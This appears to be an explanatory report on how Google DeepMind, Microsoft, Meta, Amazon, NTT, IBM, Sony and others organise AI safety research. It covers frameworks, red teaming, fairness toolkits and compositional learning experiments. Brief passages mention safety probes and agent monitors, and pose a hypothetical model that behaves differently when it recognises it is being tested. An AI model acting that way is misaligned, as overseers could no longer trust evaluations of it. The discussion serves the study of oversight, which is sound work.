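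The team's safety reasons for the change may well be right, but they also lead it towards work that a division in a hurry to improve Gemini would want anyway. An outsider can't tell how much of the change came from those reasons and how much from being part of that division.

Shah and Farquhar describe how one kind of safety research moved from the laboratory to the product. The team's interpretability researchers worked on probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity and estimate, for example, whether a user is trying to get help with a cyberattack. A probe adds little computation because the model produces that activity anyway. But engineers must change the software that serves Gemini to users so that it passes the activity to the probe and responds when the probe raises an alarm. Shah and Farquhar call this a complex change that affected many parts of Google's infrastructure.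 They say it helped to have started well before the probes were needed, and give the Frontier Safety Framework much of the credit for the early start.

The Frontier Safety Framework, which Google DeepMind first published in May 2024, sets out what the company should do as its models become more dangerous. It defines critical capability levels, the points at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra precautions, for example by giving significant help to someone planning a mass-casualty attack. Staff test each model for signs that it is approaching a level. If it is, they draw up a plan, which may involve stronger protection against theft or limits on what the model will do for users. Senior committees then review the plan.

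The second version of Google's framework, in February 2025, explained more clearly which precautions each level requires and added a section on misalignment. Shah and Farquhar say no other company's framework had one at the time. The third version, in September 2025, added harmful manipulation. It also extended formal safety reviews to some large uses of a model inside Google, because a model that speeds up AI research could be dangerous before any customer has it. Version 3.1 added a lower tier for less severe risks, with lighter obligations.

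The safety team did much of the work on the framework's first version, but many teams across Google now share that work. This gives the framework more influence on releases than a research paper would have, but leaves the original researchers with less control over it. Google both writes the rules and decides whether it has met them.

Shah and Farquhar lead the team they describe, and they also use their account to point readers to its job openings. They list projects that reached production, including monitors for AI agents that Google uses internally, which the team built with Google's security staff. They do not list proposals the Gemini teams turned down or releases Google delayed because of the team's findings. We therefore know that some of the team's research reaches the product, but not what proportion.

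### The move to global affairs

A separate team of about 90 people evaluates the risks of Gemini models, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats, according to Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*. In late August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that the team would leave Google DeepMind in early September and join the global affairs organisation, which also handles lobbying and public policy. Google's *Featured authors* lists Kent Walker as president of global affairs. Some employees feared that the team would become less independent and less able to identify dangers in new models.

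*Google moves AI responsibility team out of DeepMind raising safety independence concerns*, an unsigned summary from 0dev, reports that the team will keep its access to DeepMind's computing power and that safety teams working on model behaviour, privacy and security will stay where they are. It also warns that the move could restrict the team's direct contact with the people who build the models. In April 2024, Google said it was moving responsible AI staff into DeepMind to bring them closer to those people.

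There is a reasonable case for moving testers out, because a team that can recommend delaying Gemini should probably not depend for its budget and promotions on the person who has to deliver it on time. Global affairs has a different conflict of interest, because part of its job is to persuade governments that Google's products are safe. A test showing that a model could help with a biological weapon would be awkward for either boss. Whether the move weakens the tests will depend on whether the team can still examine unreleased models early and take bad news to senior management. Google's *AI responsibility update 2026* (2026) states that expert reviewers check each AI launch against the company's standards, so there is a formal opportunity to object.

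### The DeepMind Institute

On 16 September 2026, Google and Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, a publisher of essays. Its directors are Hassabis; Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, who is also the institute's managing editor; and James Manyika, who heads Google's research, labs, technology and society group. Curi (2026) reports in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* that the founders want to make academic research accessible to the public and give researchers inside and outside Google a place to debate AGI's effects on society.

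The launch essays cover economic policy, utopian thinking and the testing of frontier models. In one, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue for preserving people's ability to read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. The essay draws on the safety team's research, for which Shah and Dragan's colleagues did the experiments at Google DeepMind. The institute needs authors and editors rather than the researchers, computing power and models that a laboratory needs.

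The DeepMind Institute could still affect safety research by changing what other developers or governments think is worth doing. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the directors name loss of control over future self-improving systems as a concern in the launch essay. But publishing an essay through the institute does not commit Google to anything. The institute states that its pieces reflect their authors' ideas, not Google's official view. This leaves authors freer to disagree with company policy, and it also lets Google benefit from a thoughtful essay on transparency without promising to follow it when building its next model.

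### Microsoft

Microsoft has long kept basic research, attacks on its own products and internal rules in three separate parts of the company. Microsoft Research, founded in 1991, is a large, traditional corporate lab, and in 2020 it came under Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Computer scientists and social scientists in its FATE group (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI) study questions such as how to measure whether a system treats groups of people differently. They publish much of what they find. The group has no authority over products, but its research reaches product teams through tools, advice and the company's rules. For example, researchers at Microsoft Research started Fairlearn, a free software toolkit that compares a model's errors across groups and helps engineers reduce the differences.

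Microsoft's AI red team, which dates from 2018, works closer to release. It attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses before an enemy does. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (January 2025) describes the team's tests of both models and finished applications, and stresses that the same model can be risky in one product and harmless in another. Most of this work is routine testing, though it often raises questions for researchers.

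Microsoft used its red team's results to retrain its small Phi-3 language models. The developers first trained the models on examples of safe behaviour, and the red team then looked for prompts that still produced harmful answers. The developers used those failures to prepare new training examples, trained the models again and gave them back to the red team, repeating the process several times before release. Microsoft could retrain the models directly because it was developing them itself. With a model from OpenAI, Microsoft can add filters and instructions around it, but has to rely on OpenAI to change the original training.

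Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, created in 2019, sets the company's internal rules. It is part of the legal and corporate affairs department under Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Its Responsible AI Standard requires teams to assess a system's possible effects before release and to submit sensitive uses, such as those that could affect someone's legal rights or cause injury, for additional review. When Microsoft published the second version of the standard in June 2022, it announced that it would withdraw features meant to infer people's emotions, gender or age from their faces. Experts inside and outside the company had questioned whether reading emotions this way had any scientific basis, though academic criticism alone might not have led Microsoft to remove the feature.

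However, formal authority to stop a release only works if the product team submits the release for review. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models, but in 2024 Microsoft confirmed to the *New York Times* that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the board reviewed it.

Microsoft has also begun building larger models of its own. Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, heads Microsoft's AI division and announced a superintelligence team there in November 2025. He promised that the team's systems would remain under human control. Neither FATE nor the policy office trains frontier models, so if the team succeeds, Microsoft will need alignment researchers inside a model-building unit, as Google has.

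Microsoft does not publish how it divides its computing power between these groups, whose needs differ a lot. Interviewing engineers about fairness takes almost no computing, and testing a finished model takes much less than training one. A group that wants to know how a change in training affects a large model's behaviour may have to train several versions.

### Meta and Amazon

Meta's best-known research lab is FAIR, now short for Fundamental AI Research, which Facebook founded in 2013 under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks. LeCun ran it much like a university department, where researchers published openly and had considerable freedom to choose their projects. Most of their work was on making machines see, translate and learn, and only some was safety research as the AI safety field uses the term.

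Meta has moved FAIR several times. In 2022 it put FAIR in the division that makes virtual reality headsets, and in early 2024 it brought FAIR closer to the group building generative AI products. In 2025 Meta created Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, who had run the data company Scale AI, and that August it divided the new organisation into four parts. TBD Lab, a small group, trained the largest models, while FAIR did longer-term research. The other two handled products and infrastructure, including the computing clusters. Wang told employees that FAIR would supply ideas for TBD Lab to use in its large training runs. LeCun left at the end of the year to start his own company.

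This arrangement gives FAIR's researchers a clear route to a product, but only through another team, TBD Lab. If someone at FAIR discovers a better way to detect deception, TBD Lab has to decide whether to spend time on it during a training run that may cost a great deal. It will probably be more willing to adopt a method that also makes the model more capable. FAIR has kept its name and some of its purpose, but it now reports to an executive whose main task is to build leading models.

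Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, covered catastrophic harm from cyberattacks and from chemical or biological weapons. Under that version, Meta would not release a model it judged high-risk, and would stop developing one that posed a critical risk until it found a way to reduce the danger. Routine changes to its apps go through a different process. NPR reported in May 2025, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Meta replied that people would still handle new and complex issues. Automation may speed up the review of minor changes, but it gives researchers fewer chances to raise unusual concerns.

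Amazon divides the work in a similar way, with more emphasis on its cloud customers. One organisation builds its Nova models, and in December 2025 Amazon placed it under Peter DeSantis, a senior executive who also became responsible for Amazon's custom chips. Amazon Web Services, the cloud business, has its own responsible AI scientists and employs university professors part-time. One of its products grew out of years of research on automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to prove that software behaves as intended. A customer writes down rules, such as a company's sick leave policy, and the system checks whether a chatbot's answers follow from them. This helps catch false answers, but it would not detect a model that was secretly pursuing its own goals. Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, also published in February 2025, covers more extreme dangers.

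### Freedom to choose problems and influence on releases

These units follow three basic arrangements, although a company can use all of them at once.

| | Examples | Freedom to choose problems | Influence on a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate research lab | FATE at Microsoft Research; FAIR for most of its history | Usually high | Indirect; another team has to adopt the work |
| Safety team in the model-building unit | AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind | Moderate; the needs of current models compete with longer-term questions | Direct access to training and monitoring, under a boss who is also responsible for the release |
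| Central policy office | Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI | Low; products and laws bring most of the cases | Can demand changes or refuse approval, if senior executives support it |

Suppose a researcher finds that a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In a separate lab, she could spend two years finding out why and publish an explanation that helps every developer. Meanwhile, her own company might release three models using the old tests. On a safety team next to the model builders, she could make the tests more realistic before the next release, though she might have to move to a new problem before understanding the first. Someone in a policy office could require realistic tests for every future model, but he would probably not have discovered the problem and might struggle to judge whether a team had fixed it.

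The policy office depends on researchers to work out what its rules should require, and researchers depend on the office to make product teams comply. Splitting the work between units can also leave gaps. For example, the lab might study deception while the model builders measure harmful answers and the policy office checks paperwork. All three can do their jobs well without anyone testing the new model for deception.

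Putting safety researchers in the model-building unit seems best for problems that require changes to training, since only that unit can make them. It works less well for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, because the company needs someone who has access to the model and will not suffer for delaying the release. A separate lab is most useful for questions that may take longer than a product cycle to answer, which include much of basic research.

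### Does the research reach product teams?

A company's organisation chart doesn't show whether engineers use what its researchers produce. The broadest evidence on this is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 peer-reviewed studies that collected evidence from people working on AI in industry and were published between 2019 and August 2025. The reviewers started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases for more, and then followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, with 27 participants on average. Another 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, but only two ran controlled experiments.

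Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had already published studies of the kind they reviewed. They have some interest in finding that this research matters, and perhaps also that companies need more of it. But they don't simply praise their employer's products, and some of their evidence that engineers misuse fairness tools comes from Deng and Balayn's own earlier studies.

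The review finds that research now reaches product teams more often, especially as software. Before 2022, people in these studies had seldom used toolkits such as Microsoft's Fairlearn, IBM's AIF360 or Google's What-If Tool, and some had never heard of them. Since 2023, many participants have reported using such tools and adapting them to their needs. Companies have also created specialist jobs and made fairness tests and documentation more routine, and some now count good documentation towards employees' performance targets.

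Engineers can misuse fairness tools. Deng and colleagues describe some who tried to remove bias by deleting sex from the data, which often fails because other details can reveal a person's sex. Others ran every fairness measure in a toolkit and picked some to justify their model, which is easy because the measures can give conflicting results. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of each are qualified. A hiring model selects 40 men, all qualified, and 40 women, of whom only 20 are qualified. A team could call the model fair by reporting only that it passes a test of equal selection rates, since it selects 40% of each group, even though it selects 80% of the qualified men and only 40% of the qualified women.

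More than 120 of the 161 papers mention a lack of expertise or training, and more than 120 mention that companies give responsible AI less priority than other AI development. Product teams often set the schedule, which leaves time for only a superficial check. More than 100 papers report that guidelines and tools are too abstract for everyday engineering. Only 19 papers proposed something designed for a particular application, industry or stage of development. One example is Farsight, which researchers designed with 10 practitioners to help people spot possible harms while building a prototype. Engineers may be more likely to adopt tools like this because using them doesn't add a separate step to their work.

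Leaders were more willing to pay when customers asked for explanations or a law required them. This fits the economics of safety research, since customer demand and legal requirements both give the firm a larger share of the benefit. It also suggests that a good research result may go unused for years until a regulator or large customer takes an interest.

The paper counts do not measure how common these problems are among firms. One hundred and twenty papers could describe the same difficulty at a fairly small number of well-known companies, and people who agree to an interview about responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do. The evidence of progress is also weaker than it looks, because most studies compare different people over time. One of the better studies interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They described a wider shift towards taking AI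 ethics seriously, though they may have learned what a researcher hoped to hear.

The review also covers mostly Western companies, and only nine studies included participants from Asia. It gives inconsistent figures for the share of papers with American participants, about 80% in one place and 38% in another.

The review offers only indirect evidence about the AGI Safety and Alignment Team at Google DeepMind. Most of the studies concern older systems that predict outcomes such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, and many focus on fairness or explanation. An engineer can add a fairness test to a loan model without retraining a frontier system or delaying a release that a whole division depends on. Deng and colleagues call for research inside frontier labs, including Google DeepMind, and would like researchers to follow teams over long periods instead of relying on single interviews, though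 they acknowledge that getting access is difficult.

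## How do conglomerates that do not build leading AI models organise it?

NTT, IBM, Sony and Fujitsu aren't competing with Google and OpenAI to build the most capable AI models, so their researchers mostly study small experimental models, models that other developers have released, or the data people use to test models. These firms do build some AI systems, such as NTT's tsuzumi, a language model that can run on a single graphics chip, and Granite, IBM's family of business models. But their researchers have no model comparable to Google's Gemini to work on, whereas a safety team at Google DeepMind can help change how Google trains the next Gemini model.

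### NTT Research

NTT grew out of Japan's state telephone monopoly, and the finance minister still holds about 36% of its shares, excluding those NTT itself holds, according to NTT's *Annual Securities Report* (2026). For years a special law required NTT's holding company and its two regional telephone companies to promote research and disseminate the results. Parliament ended that duty on 17 April 2024, partly to make the group more competitive abroad, according to The Japan Times' *NTT law revised to increase competitiveness* (2024). NTT can now keep its results secret, and the official outline, Japanese Law Translation's *Act Partially Amending the Act on Nippon Telegraph and Telephone Corporation, etc*, says the change also lets the companies conduct research more independently.

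The duty never applied directly to NTT Research, which NTT opened in Silicon Valley in July 2019. It started with 15 researchers in three labs, which covered physics and computing, cryptography, and medical data (NTT Research, *World-class research center opens in Palo Alto*, 2019). By April 2025 it had more than 50 (Ubergizmo, *NTT Research Launches New Physics of Artificial Intelligence Group*, 2025). NTT's own journal describes its task as basic research that could create new business in five to ten years (NTT Technical Review, *Establishment of NTT Research, Inc*). The OECD's term for this is oriented basic research, and most product teams could not wait that long for results.

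The physics lab became interested in AI because it wanted to design computers that use far less energy, and it thought that understanding neural networks would help. Hidenori Tanaka, a physicist, led its work on intelligent systems. On 10 April 2025 NTT Research made his team a separate unit, the Physics of Artificial Intelligence Group. The group's own page now calls it a lab, though the company's announcements still call it a group. In its launch announcement, NTT Research (2025) gave it three aims:

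- to understand the mechanisms of AI well enough to build ethics in "from within", instead of patching a finished model with further training
- to create simplified AI systems that researchers can control, as experimental physicists do, and watch them learn and make predictions step by step
- to "heal the breach of trust" between AI and the people who operate it, through better operations and control of data

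The group's aim of watching simplified systems learn is the easiest to check, because it describes a method that the group's papers use. Nobody could tell when the group had met its aim of healing a breach of trust.

The announcement named a core team of three: Tanaka, the research scientist Maya Okawa and Ekdeep Singh Lubana, a postdoctoral fellow. The team may have changed since then. A list of papers in NTT Research's *How Do AI Systems Form Beliefs, Organize Knowledge, Learn More Efficiently* (2026) gives Lubana's affiliations as NTT and Harvard on one paper, but only Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, on another.

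### The link with Harvard

A group this small depends on universities. The physics lab signed a joint research agreement with Harvard's Center for Brain Science in 2021, and the new group still works with the centre. It also works with Gautam Reddy, a former NTT scientist now at Princeton, and at its launch it planned to work with Surya Ganguli at Stanford. The many other institutions named in NTT's announcements, including MIT, Caltech and NASA's Ames Research Center, are partners of the physics lab rather than the new group.

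In April 2024 NTT Research's charitable foundation also gave money to Harvard's Center for Brain Science for research on the "physics of intelligence". The gift covers two years and could continue for up to three more, which would bring the total to more than $1.7 million. It can support two postdoctoral researchers, equipment, travel and seminars, and Harvard keeps full control over how the fund is administered (NTT Research, 2024). Kazu Gomi, the company's chief executive, told Harvard's student newspaper that NTT had looked for professors "in line with what we think and what we dream of" (Chae, Djerdjerian and Fields, *Harvard Center for Brain Science Receives Up to $1.7 Million Gift*).

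Harvard's control is a limited safeguard. Tanaka leads both NTT's group and the Harvard programme that bears NTT's name, according to the World Economic Forum's *Hidenori Tanaka*. All four authors who list NTT as an employer on a 2026 paper about how language models organise emotions also list the Harvard programme. A Harvard address on one of the group's papers therefore doesn't mean that someone outside NTT has checked the work.

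Some outside money and advice also reach the research. Lubana did his doctorate at the University of Michigan, partly on public grants. According to *Ekdeep Singh Lubana*, a biography published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, Tanaka and the AI safety researcher David Krueger would jointly advise his later work at Harvard. The biography describes his doctoral research as a study of what could make the regulation of AI risks fail, such as abilities that appear suddenly. His work thus connected a telecoms company, two universities and a safety charity.

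### How much NTT spends on it

For years, NTT Research's announcements ended by citing the whole NTT group's annual research and development budget of $3.6 billion. The figure goes back at least to 2019, when Gomi used it to describe a research organisation with more than 6,000 staff. Split equally among 6,000 people, the budget would come to $600,000 each, or about $30 million for 50 researchers and $1.8 million for a team of three. This is only a rough guide, since theorists who train small models probably cost less than engineers who build communications equipment.

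NTT's more recent totals vary with what they include. It reports research and development costs of 278.6 billion yen for the year to March 2026 (about $1.8 billion at recent exchange rates), or 638.9 billion yen including the cost of turning research into services. Core research alone came to 130.6 billion yen. NTT also recorded 117.0 billion yen of revenue from core research, probably mostly from other group companies, since the accounts cancel out a similar amount of research payments between divisions.

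None of these figures covers NTT Research separately, let alone Tanaka's group. Among its projects, NTT tells shareholders most about optical links between chips, quantum computers, a space business and hydrogen pipelines. The closest thing to a published budget for the physics of AI is the gift to Harvard of a little over $300,000 a year.

### How a model learns to combine concepts

One of the team's best-known experiments cost little because it used simple pictures instead of a large chatbot. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) investigated why image generators can combine some learned concepts but not others. A generator might produce a convincing lizard in a colour that no lizard has, yet fail to change the colour of a panda. This is hard to investigate in a commercial system because its training data contain too many pictures for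 researchers to know which combinations appear in them.

The researchers therefore made their own data. Each picture showed one object that was a circle or triangle, red or blue, and large or small, which gives eight combinations. They trained a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually turning random noise into a picture. The training data included only four combinations: a large red circle and the three objects that differ from it in one property. The researchers requested objects with a three-digit code instead of words, so that they could not mistake an error in processing language for a failure to draw the object.

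As training went on, the researchers had the model draw all eight combinations and used simple classifiers to judge whether each picture had the right shape, colour and size. The model first learned the combinations in its training data, then those that differed from a training example in one respect, and finally the small blue triangle, which differed in two. By the fourth pass through the data, it had learned rough shapes and sizes, but it still drew most things red because red was more common. It learned to make the small blue triangle blue only at about the fortieth pass, and then its score rose abruptly.

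The rise is abrupt because the probabilities multiply. If a model gets each of three concepts right half the time, independently of the others, it gets all three right in 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 of its attempts, or one in eight.

| Chance of getting each concept right | Chance of getting all three right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% |
| 70% | 34% |
| 90% | 73% |
| 99% | 97% |

Between the first row and the third, skill at each concept nearly doubles, while success at the whole task rises almost sixfold. One weak concept can also keep success at the whole task low. If the model always gets shape and size right but colour only 10% of the time, its average score across the three concepts is 70%, but it draws the correct object only 10% of the time.

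Okawa and colleagues also worked out how the delay should grow with the number of concepts. Suppose the model has a chance p of acquiring any particular ability at each step of training. After t steps it has that ability with probability 1 − (1 − p)^t, and all of n abilities with probability (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n. If p is 10%, the model is more likely than not to have a single ability after 7 steps, all of three after 15 and all of ten after 26. A skill that needs ten abilities therefore takes less than four times as long as a skill that needs one, and many complicated skills could appear fairly close together.

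This matters for tests of dangerous capabilities. For example, a cyberattack might require a model to find a flaw, write a program to exploit it and avoid detection. An evaluation that counts only complete attacks could show success in one attempt in eight and, a few months later, in almost three in four. Testing each step separately would give earlier warning. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes the related argument that many apparently sudden abilities come from scoring methods that give no credit for partial success. But a company that wants to know whether an attack will work still has good reason to count complete attacks, so it needs both measures.

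The formula can't forecast when a real model will become able to carry out such an attack, because nobody has a complete list of the abilities involved or knows how quickly a model acquires each one. The abilities may also not be independent. A model that gets each of three steps right half the time would complete the task one time in eight if the steps were independent, but half the time if its successes always coincided, and never if all three never coincided. The formula also assumes that a model never forgets an ability, which the team's own experiments contradict.

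In one of those experiments, the only small objects in the training data were triangles, and the model drew small triangles when the researchers asked for small circles. Further training on a large blue triangle didn't correct this. When the researchers added small circles to the training, the model lost concepts it had already learned. This gives some support to the group's wish to understand how models work internally before relying on later corrections, though it doesn't show that corrections to large chatbots usually fail this way.

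The team drew a more hopeful lesson for developers who remove harmful pictures from training data. Perfect removal is probably impossible, but the model learned to change an object's shape only after training on enough examples, so developers might only need to keep harmful examples below some critical number. But that number varies. The model learned to change colour after about ten pictures of a large blue circle, and a developer would have to know the threshold for each harmful concept before relying on this approach.

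Okawa and colleagues compare their system to the fruit flies that neuroscientists study, and warn against applying its results directly to large models. They also tried photographs of celebrities, with gender, smiling and hair colour as the concepts, but the pattern held only partly. The model learned one combination missing from its training data before some that were present. Reviewers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted the work as a study of how models learn, not as a method of making chatbots safer.

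### How to judge NTT's other results

The launch announcement also credits the group with a widely cited method for pruning neural networks (removing connections to make them smaller) and a way of removing bias from language models. The citations are some evidence that other scientists found the pruning method useful, but its main benefit is efficiency. NTT says the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recognised the bias method, but doesn't explain what form this recognition took, so it shouldn't count as an independent test.

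Conference papers are better evidence. NTT Research (2025) reports that five of the nine NTT papers at a major conference in April 2025 had authors from the new group. By December, NTT as a whole had fifteen contributions at NeurIPS, and NTT Research (2025) describes a division of labour between the company's parts. Eight contributions involved NTT Research and mostly addressed basic questions. Six came from the parent company's other labs, which concentrate on systems and applications, and one came from NTT DATA, the group's IT services business. Several of the fifteen were workshop contributions, which usually receive a lighter review than main-conference papers.

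One of the main conference papers is directly about safety. Researchers from the Harvard programme, Goodfire, Cambridge and other institutions trained probes to detect conversations in which a mistake by the model could do serious harm. The probes used about a millionth of the computation of ordinary monitors. Many organisations contributed, so NTT can claim only part of the credit. In 2026 Okawa published a study of how groups of language models can reach a biased consensus when they debate, which is relevant to proposals to have AI systems check one another.

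### IBM's free tools and Fujitsu's addition

IBM Research has more often turned its findings into software. In 2018 it released AI Fairness 360, a free toolkit with about 70 measures of bias and around ten methods for reducing it. Each method changes the training data, the training process or the trained model's decisions. Earlier that year, IBM had released a similar toolkit for defending models against attack, and in 2019 it added one for explaining their decisions. In 2020 it began transferring all three to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software.

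One method, called reweighing, shows how the toolkit works. Suppose a company once hired 60 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants, and wants to train a model on those records. The overall hiring rate was 45%, so equal rates would have meant 45 hires from each group. The method gives each hired woman a weight of 45/30, or 1.5, and each hired man a weight of 45/60, or 0.75. It adjusts the weights of rejected applicants in the same way. The two groups then have the same hiring rate in the weighted data, so a model trained on it is less likely to associate being hired with sex. The software can't determine whether equal rates are the right goal, or whether the old records correctly identified good employees.

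IBM had a commercial use for this research from the start. It announced the free toolkit together with a paid cloud service for detecting bias, and it now sells software for managing AI risks. Giving the toolkit away lets outsiders inspect the methods and introduces potential customers to IBM. However, *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits* (2021), by two outside researchers, Lee and Singh, found gaps between what practitioners needed and what such toolkits offered.

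Fujitsu, a Japanese computing and IT services group, has worked on bias against people with particular combinations of traits, which simple fairness checks miss. Suppose 50 young men, 50 older men, 50 young women and 50 older women apply for a job, and a model selects 30, 10, 10 and 30 of them respectively. The model passes separate tests for sex and age, because it selects 40% of men, 40% of women, 40% of younger applicants and 40% of older ones. Yet it selects 60% of the young men and only 20% of the young women. In 2023 Fujitsu released Intersectional Fairness through the Linux Foundation. This free software looks for such bias and tries to reduce it.

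This is useful work on trustworthiness, but most of it is applied research. Neither company designed its toolkit to reveal whether a capable model is hiding its intentions or could help someone build a weapon.

### Sony's test images

Measuring bias requires suitable data, and companies have often collected pictures of people without asking them. In 2019, IBM released descriptions of about a million faces in photographs from Flickr to help researchers make face recognition fairer. It hadn't asked the people in the photographs, and some objected when journalists told them.

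Sony AI, a research company within the Sony group, tried to show that a firm could build a test set with the consent of the people in it. Alice Xiang and colleagues described the result in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, which *Nature* published in November 2025. The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, or FHIBE, contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. The participants were paid and can withdraw their consent. They also supplied details such as their age, ancestry and pronouns, so that researchers didn't have to guess these from a face. Annotators marked the position of each person's face, body and clothing.

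With these details, a researcher can look for the causes of different error rates between groups, such as whether lighting, pose or hairstyle explains why a face detector does worse for women. Xiang and colleagues found that some models were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns, and they linked this to greater variety in hairstyles. They also tested models that connect pictures with text. One of these, BLIP-2, sometimes gave stereotyped or insulting answers about people's jobs and supposed crimes, more often for some groups than for others.

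Peer review in *Nature* gives these findings more independent support than a company announcement would. But BLIP-2 dates from 2023, so its results are weak evidence about the newest commercial models. The dataset is also small by the standards of the field, with an average of about 24 people per country or territory and roughly five pictures of each person. If a detector fails on every picture of one person in a group of 20, the group's error rate rises by five percentage points, even though the cause might be unrelated to the group, such as an unusual hat. Sony restricts the images to measuring and reducing bias, which protects participants but prevents developers from using them as ordinary training data.

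Sony could benefit from fairer computer vision, because it makes cameras and image sensors, and from a reputation for treating people well. It can pursue both without showing that a particular chatbot is safe, and it would lose little if its test made another company's model look bad.

### Confiance.ai

In France, several industrial firms shared the work instead of building separate labs. The government launched the Confiance.ai programme in 2021 with a budget of about €45 million over four years. Its 13 founding members included Airbus, Renault, the aircraft engine maker Safran, the defence company Thales and the car parts maker Valeo, as well as public research organisations. SystemX, a technology research institute near Paris, coordinated it.

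These companies mostly want to put AI into machines and factories that already have to meet strict safety requirements. Renault, for example, contributed the problem of using a model to inspect welds from photographs. Engineers have to define which lighting and camera angles the model must handle, measure how blur affects its accuracy, and make it pass unfamiliar cases to a person. A method for this could also help Airbus inspect aircraft parts, even though the two companies would share little of their data.

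A consortium makes sense when every member needs the same method and none would gain much by keeping it secret. Split equally among 13 members, €45 million is about €3.5 million each, and public money reduced what the companies had to contribute. The members still had to agree on common problems, which favours general engineering methods over a risky idea that interests only one of them. When the programme ended, members set up the European Trustworthy AI Association to maintain and extend its methods, but this doesn't show how widely the companies use them. The programme also wasn't designed to prevent misuse or loss of control of general-purpose models.

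### Research without a leading model

The clearest advantage for all these researchers is time. Gomi told Chae and colleagues that the Harvard gift could be extended so that researchers could innovate "without putting too much pressure" on themselves to deliver a product quickly. NTT has no deadline for a better drawing of a small blue triangle, so Tanaka's team can study one for as long as it remains interesting. Google DeepMind's safety researchers have chosen to work more closely on current Gemini models, which leaves less room for such questions.

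A firm without a leading model may also find it easier to publish research showing that AI safeguards fail. NTT DATA and outside researchers studied watermarks, the hidden patterns that developers put into AI-written text to make it identifiable. They recovered the secret keys and produced text that passed as watermarked. A company that had just promised regulators that its own watermark was reliable might have hesitated to publish that paper. But NTT DATA sells AI services to large businesses, and IBM sells tools for controlling AI. Such firms have some interest in convincing customers that AI is safe enough to buy but that they need help managing its risks.

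The main disadvantage is that only the company that trains a frontier model can change its training data and watch the effect. Outsiders can examine the internals of finished open-weight models, but Okawa and colleagues' experiment depended on controlling the training data, down to the number of blue circles. NTT's researchers can partly work around this by starting with a small system and then checking the result on larger released models. Nishi and colleagues, including Okawa, Lubana and Tanaka, did this in *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024). They found that changing one fact inside a small model could damage its knowledge of related facts, and then looked for the same damage in open-weight language models.

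A conglomerate that does not build leading models cannot apply its research to them directly, even when a result holds in large models. Google's safety team needed changes across the company's infrastructure before its probes could monitor Gemini. NTT can publish a probe that needs less compute, but Google, OpenAI or Anthropic would have to decide to install it.

The parent company can also lose interest, since its main products don't depend on the research. NEC, another Japanese electronics group, founded an institute in Princeton in 1988 for long-term basic research in computing and communications. In 2002 it merged the institute with another of its American labs. NTT's group is much smaller, and NTT no longer has a legal duty to promote research.

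## What has basic research in corporate labs contributed to AI safety?

At NEC's lab in Princeton, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim studied how much someone could learn about individuals by asking a database for statistics. Their work led to differential privacy, a mathematical definition of privacy that Apple, Google and the US Census Bureau have used. Corporate researchers also helped write an influential list of AI safety problems, develop a training method behind modern chatbots, and build tools for finding concepts inside neural networks. The results from NTT and Sony are newer and have had less time to influence other work. All of these researchers built on ideas from universities, so it isn't obvious what the companies added.

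### Differential privacy

Suppose a hospital reports that 412 of its patients have diabetes. A day later, after one more person has registered, it reports 413. Anyone who knows who registered can now tell that this person has diabetes, although the hospital published no names. In 2003, Dinur and Nissim proved more generally that if a database gives accurate enough answers to enough questions, an attacker can reconstruct almost all of it. Adding random noise to the answers can prevent this, but too much noise makes the answers useless.

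*Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2016), the journal version of a 2006 paper, shows how much noise is enough to protect privacy. Cynthia Dwork and Frank McSherry did the work at Microsoft Research in Silicon Valley. Kobbi Nissim had moved to Ben-Gurion University, and Adam Smith was at the Weizmann Institute, both in Israel.

Their definition compares two databases, x and x′, that are identical except for one person's data. A randomised procedure M turns a database into a published answer. M is ε-differentially private (ε is the Greek letter epsilon) if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

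Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

This means that one person's data can't make any answer more than e^ε times as likely as it would be without that data. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. If ε is zero, the answer doesn't depend on the data at all, so it is perfectly private but contains no information about the data.

Social scientists had been using a procedure that meets this definition, called randomised response, since the 1960s. It lets people answer embarrassing questions safely. Suppose a survey asks whether people have evaded tax. Each person secretly flips a coin. If it lands tails, they answer truthfully. If it lands heads, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is. An evader therefore says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and an honest taxpayer with probability 1/4. The ratio is three to one, and it is reversed for "no", so e^ε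 = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

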